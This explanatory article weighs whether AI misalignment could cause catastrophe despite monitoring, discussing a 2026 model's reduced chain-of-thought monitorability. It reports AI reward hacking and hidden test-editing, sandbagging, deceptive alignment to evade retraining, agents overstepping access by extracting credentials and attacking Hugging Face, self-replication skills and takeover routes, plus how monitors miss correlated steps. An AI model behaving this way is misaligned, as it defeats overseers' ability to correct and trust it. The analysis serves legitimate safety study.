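# Could AI misalignment cause a civilisational catastrophe despite current monitoring and safety tools?

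## What the dispute is about

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable AI model it had yet deployed widely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably did what its developers and users intended. It also reports that Astra was harder to monitor, because its written reasoning revealed less when it misbehaved. Some researchers think that a misaligned system that nobody can reliably monitor could cause a civilisational catastrophe before anyone caught it. Others think that better-behaved models, several layers of safeguards and defensive uses of AI compensate for weaker monitoring.

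According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on the first day, and paying ChatGPT subscribers, developers and customers of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services were to get it within days. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, the company's own scale for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version refuses the more advanced tasks of this kind.

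### How the models work and what a monitor sees

Developers build a model like Astra in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and gains a great deal of knowledge by doing so. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a maths problem, and an automatic grader scores the result. Training then makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Developers choose the tasks and rewards but don't directly write the resulting behaviour, and a grader that fails to detect cheating will reward it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed" and compares the study of these systems to neuroscience. Researchers can identify small mechanisms, but they can't fully explain how the whole system works.

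Many of these models now work as agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. This makes alignment a practical matter. An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend, and misaligned when they don't. Pachocki separates goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to do the task in front of it, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to sound principles when instructions are unclear or the situation is strange. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run.

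Most of the misalignment that developers find is fairly mundane. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding work mainly to overeagerness and to treating anything not plainly forbidden as allowed. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI grades the severity of such conduct from 0 to 4 and reserves grade 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. It has not observed any grade 4 conduct from Astra. People who fear a catastrophe mostly fear that a later, more capable system will act on such a plan.

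Monitoring has relied heavily on the chain of thought (CoT), the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The model rereads what it has written before writing each new step. On hard problems it needs this written working, so anyone who reads it can see much of how the model got to its answer. Pachocki explains that OpenAI expected the text to be candid because the company rewards the outcome and tries to leave the reasoning ungraded, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad idea there. Reading the CoT cannot reveal anything that a model can do without writing it down.

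A monitor is a person or, usually, a second AI model that checks for misbehaviour. OpenAI tests monitors with access to only the chain of thought, only the actions and their results, or everything. Developers can also look at the model's internal numerical states, a technique called activation monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with these probes as the first layer, followed by AI reviewers and investigators, and finally human responders. A monitor's access affects what it can detect. A log of actions will usually show that an agent destroyed some data, but rarely whether an agent that did badly on a test did so on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

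Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer what a model did, or why, from the information available to the monitor. It falls when a model can do more without written reasoning, and it may fall when a model gets better at shaping that reasoning on instruction, an ability called chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' limited control as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had far more control than earlier models.

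Monitoring is one safeguard among several:

- Alignment training uses examples and rewards to teach a model to respect limits.
- Tests before release put the model in staged situations where misbehaving would be useful, and record what it does.
- Isolation confines an agent to a closed computing environment, or sandbox, with no route to outside systems.
- Classifiers, which are models that sort requests and actions into permitted and suspect, can halt work automatically.
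- Human reviewers get the most serious alerts and can shut a job down.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this arrangement "defense in depth". The hope is that if one layer fails, another will catch the problem.

### What would count as a catastrophe

A civilisational catastrophe is human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or a collapse from which societies could not recover. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people cannot stop them. A lasting takeover would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived. It could also be gradual. In his newsletter *Import AI 410*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, describes people who go into AI policy because they fear that humans will gradually lose all their power and perhaps die out.

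The important word in these definitions is "permanent". An AI agent could wipe a company's records, black out a city or even kill people, and societies would survive to repair the damage and change the rules. The July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was serious but recoverable, so it was not a small version of such a catastrophe. It may be evidence about how a catastrophe could begin, but it takes a further argument to show that an attack like this could lead to one, and much of the dispute is about whether that argument works.

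Misuse is, in principle, a separate danger from misalignment. If someone gets an obedient model to help make a pathogen, the model is aligned with that person, whose purpose is harmful. Pachocki doubts that the two dangers will stay separate, because he expects that an agent trained and instructed to do harm could go beyond what its operator wanted, so that misuse turns into misalignment.

### The two views

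The catastrophe view is that misaligned systems that cannot be reliably monitored pose a substantial risk of civilisational catastrophe. Holding this view does not require believing that Astra is plotting anything. Developers cannot yet read a model's aims directly, so they infer them from its behaviour, much of it observed in tests. A model might behave well in tests but differently in an unfamiliar situation, or it might behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deception in AI systems, examined Astra before release and found few instances of misbehaviour. It did not consider this substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra so often remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

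When models were weaker and reasoned at length in text, developers could monitor them for misalignment, and a missed problem rarely did serious harm. As models become more capable, each missed problem can do more harm, and some of the same progress lets models do more of their reasoning where no monitor can read it. If a system with aims of its own could outmanoeuvre the people running it, they might not get a second attempt at aligning it, which distinguishes this risk from ordinary engineering risk.

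People who argue for this view differ widely in how sure they are. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, the theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, an AI too clever for its creators to understand or control, would inevitably lead to doom. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on safety at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives".

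Others focus on monitoring. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety nonprofit Nightingale, called the lack of insight into models' reasoning an even bigger deal than the Hugging Face attack. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", which he found extremely concerning, according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Neither predicted extinction in these remarks, and not everyone who worries about monitorability expects it.

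The offset view is that gains in alignment and other safeguards make up for the loss of monitoring. A monitor catches bad behaviour but doesn't make a model behave well. The important measure is how much serious misbehaviour gets past all the safeguards together, which depends on how often the model attempts it. If the model makes half as many attempts, a monitor can miss twice the share of them and the same number will get through.

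Monitors can still detect some misbehaviour. OpenAI saw Astra evade them mostly in tests where researchers had told it to. Monitors with access to actions as well as reasoning were much better at detecting sabotage, though not sandbagging. Isolating a model works whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time.

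OpenAI is the main advocate of the offset view. In the system card, it calls the model's underlying alignment the main lever for avoiding harm in a large public release and says there is no substitute for it. OpenAI says it was confident in releasing Astra despite the drop in monitorability because the model had greater respect for restrictions. OpenAI also sells the model and ran most of the tests. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to look at what outside testers could and could not confirm.

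These views overlap, because the offset view, as its main advocate Pachocki holds it, is a conditional claim about the present. He defends Astra as significantly better aligned than Sol. In the same essay, he writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is shrinking, that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence, and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns become commonplace. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki also helped write a 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries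 over to new situations, but it did not give the limit in the system card.

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three questions: whether a particular model is safe to deploy, whether the trend in AI development is safe, and whether catastrophe is possible at all. Much of the disagreement is easier to follow when it is clear which one someone is answering.

Whether Astra is safe to deploy depends on tests of Astra and on the safeguards around it. OpenAI considers it safe to deploy, and a person could agree while still fearing what comes later. But "deploy" is ambiguous, because a model also runs inside the company that built it, during training, testing and research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the attack. That is somewhat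 reassuring about customers' use of the model, but less so about what happens before a model reaches customers. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools.

Much of the alarm in September was about how successive models compare, which determines whether the trend is safe. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes the reaction to reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that passes data through the same layers of a model several times before the model writes its next piece of text. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts were less worried about Astra than about rival companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group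 AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Tomek Korbak, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the downward trend.

Later evidence has mostly supported them about the direction. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) found that better pretraining and some design changes help models to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models scale. OpenAI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The results, which Mowshowitz reviews critically in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, were about the same as its predecessor's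 on most alignment tests, but in some tests the new model was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. This counts against the offset view, because trading monitorability for alignment looks much worse when monitorability falls again and alignment doesn't improve, even if monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

No test of a current model can settle whether catastrophe is possible at all, because the answer depends on theoretical claims about goals, power and control in systems that do not exist yet. Perfect behaviour today tells us little about what a far more capable model would do, and cheating on a coding task does not show that a model could take over anything. The truth of the theoretical claims does not depend on anyone's motives, though some people dismiss the whole subject as marketing by companies that want their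 products to sound powerful.

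## The theoretical argument that misalignment could end in catastrophe

The argument that misalignment could end in catastrophe is older than Astra, and most of it concerns systems that do not exist yet. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), a peer-reviewed version of the argument, says that AI could learn to act deceptively if it surpasses people at many critical tasks and developers train it the way they train today's best models.

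Paul Christiano made a more urgent case in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that anyone who tried to stop such a takeover would have about as much chance as one citizen trying to stop the US military.

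The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, splits the problem in two. AI agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity, and they might be motivated to do it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, asks his audience to judge these claims separately, because a person who finds the first one far-fetched can still ask how safe everyone would be if it came true. Adding the safeguards that stand between motive and disaster gives five premises:

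1. Training can give an AI system aims that nobody intended.
2. Such a system has reason to conceal those aims, or to pursue them only when nobody is watching.
3. Monitoring misses this.
4. The system, or many copies of it, can gain enough power to do irreversible harm.
5. People fail to correct the error in time.

All five conditions have to hold for the same system at about the same time, because a model with bad aims can do only minor harm if it has no power, and a powerful model may be beneficial if its aims are good.

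### Training can produce aims nobody intended

Christiano starts with reinforcement learning, which scores a model on its result and not on how the model got it. So if a model can get full marks by finding the answers or altering the test, training teaches it to do that. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares this to a pupil who gets hold of the exam answers instead of learning the material.

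Researchers have long known that an AI system can earn rewards by doing things its designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game in which it got points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same few targets, without finishing the race.

Developers can penalise the cheating they detect, but undetected cheating still gets full marks. Training therefore encourages models both to cheat less and to hide their cheating better, and the balance depends on how good the grader is. Christiano believes that models do sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

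One of those fixes looks promising. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) reports that the startup Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe, a small model that reads the larger model's internal states, to penalise internal signs of cheating as well as the act. Goodfire says this sharply reduces the tendency to cheat, but it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

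The cheating may not amount to an aim. A model that edits a test file may only have learned a trick that works on coding tasks. In an interview with Persuasion, Nate Soares cites users' reports of a coding model that admitted changing the tests, apologised, and then changed them again while concealing it. He concludes that the model in some sense knew what its users wanted and did something else. These reports are anecdotes, and they fit a bad habit about as well as a lasting goal, but they are evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they misunderstand the request.

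Developers also train models directly to behave well, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each of the two main methods. One method is to reward good conduct during ordinary task training, with an AI judge comparing the model's actions to a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training includes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people, but they took other actions that were far outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

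The other way builds on what a model learns in pretraining. Developers write training texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards acting like the well-behaved characters it has read about. Pachocki worries that if developers then train the model hard on very difficult objectives, it can learn to reason like a person making excuses, so that each thought sounds decent but the reasoning as a whole favours whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

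Experiments support the idea that what a model reads in training affects how it behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AI behaves. The models that read more invented documents about misaligned AI behaved worse. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that documents about well-behaved AI may also improve behaviour. This is encouraging for the pretraining method, but the models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the experiment doesn't settle whether the benefit would survive the amount of task training that a leading model gets.

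Both of Pachocki's worries are about generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary testing doesn't make up for the lack of one. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and they may then behave differently on new inputs. Good behaviour in training is therefore compatible with more than one underlying aim.

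The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Soares runs, takes the most pessimistic view of how likely the aim is to be bad. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals. Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection "optimised" people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting sugar, fat and many other things that used to go along with reproductive success. Once people could invent junk food, the taste for sugar no longer led to healthy eating. MIRI expects training to give AI similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which diverge from it as the system gets smarter.

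Carlsmith doubts that the analogy with evolution fits language models so neatly. Evolution couldn't have made early humans care directly about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about honesty, kindness and duty, so they already have those concepts for further training to build on. He also complains that some pessimists count every alignment failure as evidence but dismiss every success as noise. Developers have made fairly decent assistants without extraordinary effort, which he thinks should also count as evidence. The researcher Owain Evans, interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that narrow training in good behaviour may spread into broader good behaviour, just as narrow training in bad behaviour can spread.

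Evans doesn't think this makes current methods reliable enough. In one of his tests, people asked Anthropic's model Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The bias is small, but presumably nobody intended it, and a user couldn't notice it from a single answer.

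Evan Hubinger of Anthropic takes a position between the optimists and MIRI, which expects present methods to fail. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question. He calls most current models pretty well aligned and is now less worried that pretraining alone could produce a scheming system. But he worries that developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, which would make success with today's models weak evidence about how hard alignment is. People can still read what a model did and check whether it was acceptable, and the misaligned models found so far were easy to recognise.

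Hubinger's version is easier to defend, since it does not require anyone to know what goals a superintelligence would have.

Carlsmith's main objection applies even if MIRI is right about strange motives. If training leaves an AI with a tangle of inhuman drives, the AI will behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations, but those need not be the situations that matter, and the odd behaviour need not involve seizing power. Image classifiers process pictures in a very inhuman way, and a carefully altered picture of a gorilla can cause one to label it a school bus, but they still get most pictures right.

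Carlsmith thinks the pessimists have in mind an AI that will rule the universe unchecked, in which case any flaw in its values might be fatal. Developers are trying to build something more modest, an assistant that follows instructions safely and lets people correct it. Nobody has shown that this kind of safety is as fragile as an all-powerful ruler's values would be. Carlsmith concedes that one serious problem remains, because an AI that pursues a long-term outcome tenaciously and creatively has a reason to get around people who are in its way, whether or not its motives are strange.

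### Why a system might hide its aims

MIRI illustrates that reason with Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates its opponent. Similarly, an AI can achieve almost any long-term goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal and has more resources. People who might switch it off or retrain it are obstacles. While they can still do so, its best strategy is to behave well and wait. MIRI observes that fairly unintelligent humans can do this, so a superintelligence certainly could.

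Current chatbots don't behave much like Stockfish. Hubinger gives a step-by-step account of how later systems might come to:

1. Companies will pay a great deal for AI that can do long jobs in the real world, such as running a business, so developers will train for this. Jobs like that reward gathering money and influence.
2. Enough of this training produces an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals.
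3. Most agents of that kind would pretend to be aligned during training, so that their goals survive into deployment.
4. Once an agent is pretending, its behaviour already earns the reward, so training has nothing left to correct. Its real goals can stay wrong or drift further.

In late 2025 he thought that developers had barely begun on the long jobs, so he regarded this route as the most worrying and as one that nobody had really encountered. The argument depends most on the third step, which is also the hardest to test, because a model that pretended perfectly would look exactly like an aligned one. Since good behaviour can't refute the claim, the claim needs independent support.

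Christiano describes a route to catastrophe that requires a less ambitious AI. A system that pursues high scores, and loses marks when people discover its cheating, has a reason to keep people from looking. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his view that this could lead the systems of 2028 to prefer that people rely on hacked or manipulated information, that people be distracted, or that fewer people pay attention. He sees the Hugging Face attack as an early version of this pattern, though the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

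However, hiding a cheat is far less extreme than overthrowing a government. A model whose only goal is a high score on its current task has no obvious reason to plan for next year, and controlling the grading software might be enough to achieve that goal. For the argument to work, the goal has to grow into protecting the score from interference indefinitely, or training on long tasks has to produce lasting goals in some other way. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the cheating that researchers have seen.

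Misaligned models have also been bad at hiding so far. They have tended to write their schemes in the chain of thought, and staged scenarios could draw out the behaviour. Hubinger expects this to change, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests. He also argues that a weak model can't convincingly act like a superintelligence, so training favours simpler characters for it to play. When one of these misbehaves, it resembles a fictional villain who resorts to blackmail. A stronger model could do well by acting on its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. If that character were misaligned, it would be much better at hiding it.

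### How monitoring could miss it

Monitoring can fail for lack of evidence, which is the concern about models that reason without writing their reasoning down, but it can also fail when all the evidence is available. Hubinger points out that overseeing a less capable system is fairly easy, because a person can check the work and see what went wrong. When a system is more capable than its overseers, they may read every step of a plan and still miss the flaw in it.

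Developers already use AI to review AI, and they will have to do more of it. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. They will then depend on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems, and those systems can obscure what they are doing. If the reviewer has the same fault as the system it reviews, its review adds little.

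A plan to take power would need many steps, though, which gives monitors many chances to catch it. Suppose a monitor catches half of all suspicious steps and a plan needs ten of them. If each step has an independent chance of being caught, only about one plan in a thousand goes undetected. If a thousand copies each try such a plan, the chance that at least one goes undetected is about 62%, but the developer would receive a huge number of alarms along the way. Plans are much more likely to go undetected if the monitor's misses are correlated. A monitor that can't recognise one type of suspicious step will miss it every time, and a capable system might learn which type that is.

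Monitors may also be able to look inside the model. Hubinger is hopeful that this will work, because a more capable model can get better at pretending to be aligned without necessarily getting better at avoiding thoughts about the pretence. MIRI is doubtful, arguing that the same machinery would make a superintelligence both useful and dangerous, so there is no separate "badness" circuit to find. It also warns that if developers reject models whose thoughts look dangerous, they may end up with models whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect. Goodfire's method trains directly against such internal signals, so it will be a useful test of who is right once someone tries it on a large model.

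### Whether AI could gain enough power

To cause a civilisational catastrophe, a misaligned AI system has to gain power that people can't take back. Without that power, bad aims and poor monitoring could still do a lot of damage.

MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. Each week they would do nearly two hundred years of thinking. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, since thinking faster doesn't make a cell culture grow faster, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. It compares the resulting contest to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century.

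Christiano describes a more gradual process in which an AI system takes control of one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, gaining strength at each stage. BetaKit reports that he expects that, if progress continues as it has since 2018, there could be billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything. They could use cyberattacks, manipulation, new weapons and robots. A system that needed people to act for it could also play them off against one another. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him saying that if a government tried to shut an AI down, people in the street might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI, the government or a technology company.

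The best-known case against this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change the world. Power depends on what people connect the system to and what they allow it to decide. New technology also spreads slowly, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs.

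Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for the same reason, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital or a power company will want to see a system work reliably in small jobs before giving it large ones. Meanwhile, it can restrict what the system can access, record what it does and install automatic cut-offs. These measures work whether the system's aims are good or bad. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and would put more effort into making society resilient than into preventing anyone from building powerful AI.

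This is a good argument about hospitals and power companies, but it is weaker against a system that hides its aims, because such a system would deliberately build up a record of reliable work in small jobs. MIRI compares relying on such a record to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game. Slow adoption also doesn't protect an organisation from break-ins, since an attacker can target it before it adopts any AI. And a developer can use a new model internally from the first day. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of controlling it.

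The two camps have since found that they disagree less than it seemed. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect very fast progress. They all agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. A large part of the dispute is therefore about capabilities, specifically whether such AI is close.

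The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on whole attacks, including a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows that AI can take over a weakly defended network, but not whether it could overcome active defenders.

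AISI has also tested the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running, such as renting servers and passing identity checks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests took place in simplified conditions, and completing each step separately is easier than completing the whole process undetected. Still, a model that could reliably do so would undermine one of the simplest safeguards, turning off the computer it runs on.

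Biology would matter more for extinction, but the evidence there is weaker. In mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, so the main result was null. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

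That trial gives reason to doubt that a model's knowledge turns directly into laboratory skill. But so few people in either group finished that it could have detected only a large effect, and the models it used are now more than a year old. The participants were also novices, whereas a misaligned system might recruit experts or use an automated laboratory.

None of these tests measured whether an AI could gain power that people couldn't take back. An IMF analysis from May 2026, reprinted in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, warns that losses from an extreme cyberattack could strain funding, raise doubts about whether firms can pay their debts and disrupt wider markets. That would be serious, but societies have recovered from financial crises. To turn such a crisis into a permanent loss of control, an AI would have to keep what it took while governments, companies and other AI systems tried to get it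 back. Nobody has tested anything close to this, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so safely.

### Whether people would correct the error in time

People usually make technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and fixing it. MIRI argues that this stops working once a single failure could be fatal. Some alignment problems may appear only when a system is capable enough to take over, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt, having practised only on less dangerous systems.

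Hubinger proposes that researchers practise on similar problems by deliberately building models with known flaws and seeing which methods find and fix them. They would also use AI systems to do much of the alignment research before the hardest problems arrive. He thinks this is a very good plan, though the AI doing the research must also be trustworthy, and a race between companies might not leave enough time. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that the leading companies all have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. He thinks the plans could work, but finds it alarming that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Patel reports that Christiano similarly doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of working.

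Christiano thinks time is short because AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. He points to mathematics, where AI produced a surge of results in October 2026 that he thinks surpassed the previous decade's. If machine learning went the same way, AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, less time than most governments need to pass a law. Machine learning is messier than mathematics, as he admits, and its experiments need a lot of computing power. This part of the argument also depends on a forecast.

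He also doubts that people would stop even if they saw the danger. Each company can reason that if it holds back, another will go ahead. He considers security at the leading companies too weak, so if a developer delayed a powerful model for safety reasons, someone might steal it. He thinks it would be especially dangerous if the United States decided that further development was unsafe when an adversary already had the technology. As he put it, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough." He favours slowing down now, by not training bigger and smarter models, until the means of slowing down later are in place.

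Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that institutions learn, and that the slow spread of AI gives them time to do so. There was some support for this in 2026, when OpenAI extended its monitoring after people discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But that failure was recoverable, so the response shows only that a developer can correct a mistake when it gets a second chance. In the catastrophe scenario, people might not get one. How governments and companies would behave with less warning and more money at stake is a political question, outside the scope of a theory about AI goals.

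### How much of the argument depends on monitoring

The first half of the argument has more evidence behind it than the second. Researchers have seen training produce behaviour nobody intended, and they have seen models hide their cheating. They have not seen a model behave well for months to protect a lasting goal of its own. AI has taken over simulated networks, but researchers have not seen it hold power against determined opposition. The claim that people would fail to respond in time depends on forecasts of how fast AI will improve and how companies and governments will behave.

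Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises as if they were independent would misstate the risk, because the premises are connected. A more capable system might be better at hiding its aims, harder to monitor and more powerful all at once. A breakthrough in reading models' internal states could make hidden aims easier to find and to train away. This is one reason careful people can accept most of the same facts but reach very different estimates of the risk.

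Losing the ability to monitor a model does not by itself lead to catastrophe, because it gives the model neither bad aims nor the power to do lasting harm. A catastrophe from misalignment requires both. A model that can be monitored perfectly could still cause one if the people who saw the warning signs carried on anyway.

Monitoring catches misbehaviour as it happens, and it is also one of the main ways researchers learn whether alignment training worked. Pachocki says that the ability to check alignment techniques is at present arguably more important than the techniques themselves. If a model becomes harder to read, its developer loses a safeguard and some of the evidence that could show the model is safe without it.

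## The theoretical argument that safety gains offset weaker monitoring

OpenAI accepts that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor but still considers it safer. It treats the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an added layer. One reason is that the monitor, which runs alongside the agent, can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious, but the agent may already have done the damage by then. If a model never tries to delete the wrong files, preventing that damage doesn't depend on stopping it in time.

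OpenAI also relies on several other safeguards, so that a harmful act has to get past all of them. In the future, it hopes to use AI to secure the systems a rogue agent might attack, and to do research that would make later models better behaved. Any of these could in principle make up for weaker monitoring, depending on how much risk they remove and how much the weaker monitoring adds.

### How much better behaviour makes up for how much monitoring

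The number of harmful acts that nobody catches is:

**missed acts = tasks × rate of misbehaviour × (1 − recall)**

Recall is the share of misbehaviour cases that a monitor catches, so 1 − recall is the share it misses. Suppose a model does one million tasks and commits 100 harmful acts, a rate of one in 10,000. A monitor with 95% recall catches 95 of them and misses five. These numbers, like all those in the table, are illustrative.

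| Illustrative case, one million tasks | Harmful acts | Recall | Acts flagged | Acts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| Half the acts, slightly weaker monitor | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| Half the acts, much weaker monitor | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Half the acts, equally good monitor | 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Same number of acts, failing monitor | 100 | 47.5% | 47.5 | 52.5 |

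If a new model commits 50 harmful acts instead of 100 and recall falls from 95% to 90%, the monitor still misses five, so the better behaviour exactly offsets the weaker monitoring. If recall falls to 80%, the monitor misses ten, so twice as many harmful acts get through even though the new model misbehaves half as often.

A fall in recall from 95% to 90% doubles the share of acts that the monitor misses, from 5% to 10%, which cancels the benefit of halving the rate at which they occur. Recall that started at 99% could fall only to 98% before the benefit was gone, while recall that started at 50% could fall to zero, because missing every act is only twice as bad as missing half of them. A lower rate of acts therefore offsets a given fall in recall more easily when the monitor was already poor.

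The number of tasks also matters. If a model misbehaves half as often per task but does three times as many tasks, 50% more harmful acts get through, even if the monitor catches the same share of them. This is a realistic worry because developers will probably give more work to a model they trust more.

### Why fewer alarms don't settle the matter

Nobody can directly observe how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. A developer can count the flags its monitor raises. Ignoring false alarms, that count equals the number of acts of misbehaviour multiplied by the monitor's recall, the share of acts it catches. Suppose that, averaged over many runs, a model commits 100 acts and the monitor flags 95. If the average later falls to 47.5 flags, the model may be misbehaving half as often while recall remains 95%, or it may still be committing 100 acts while recall has fallen to 47.5%. The flag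 count is the same in both cases, but the monitor misses 2.5 acts in the first and 52.5 in the second.

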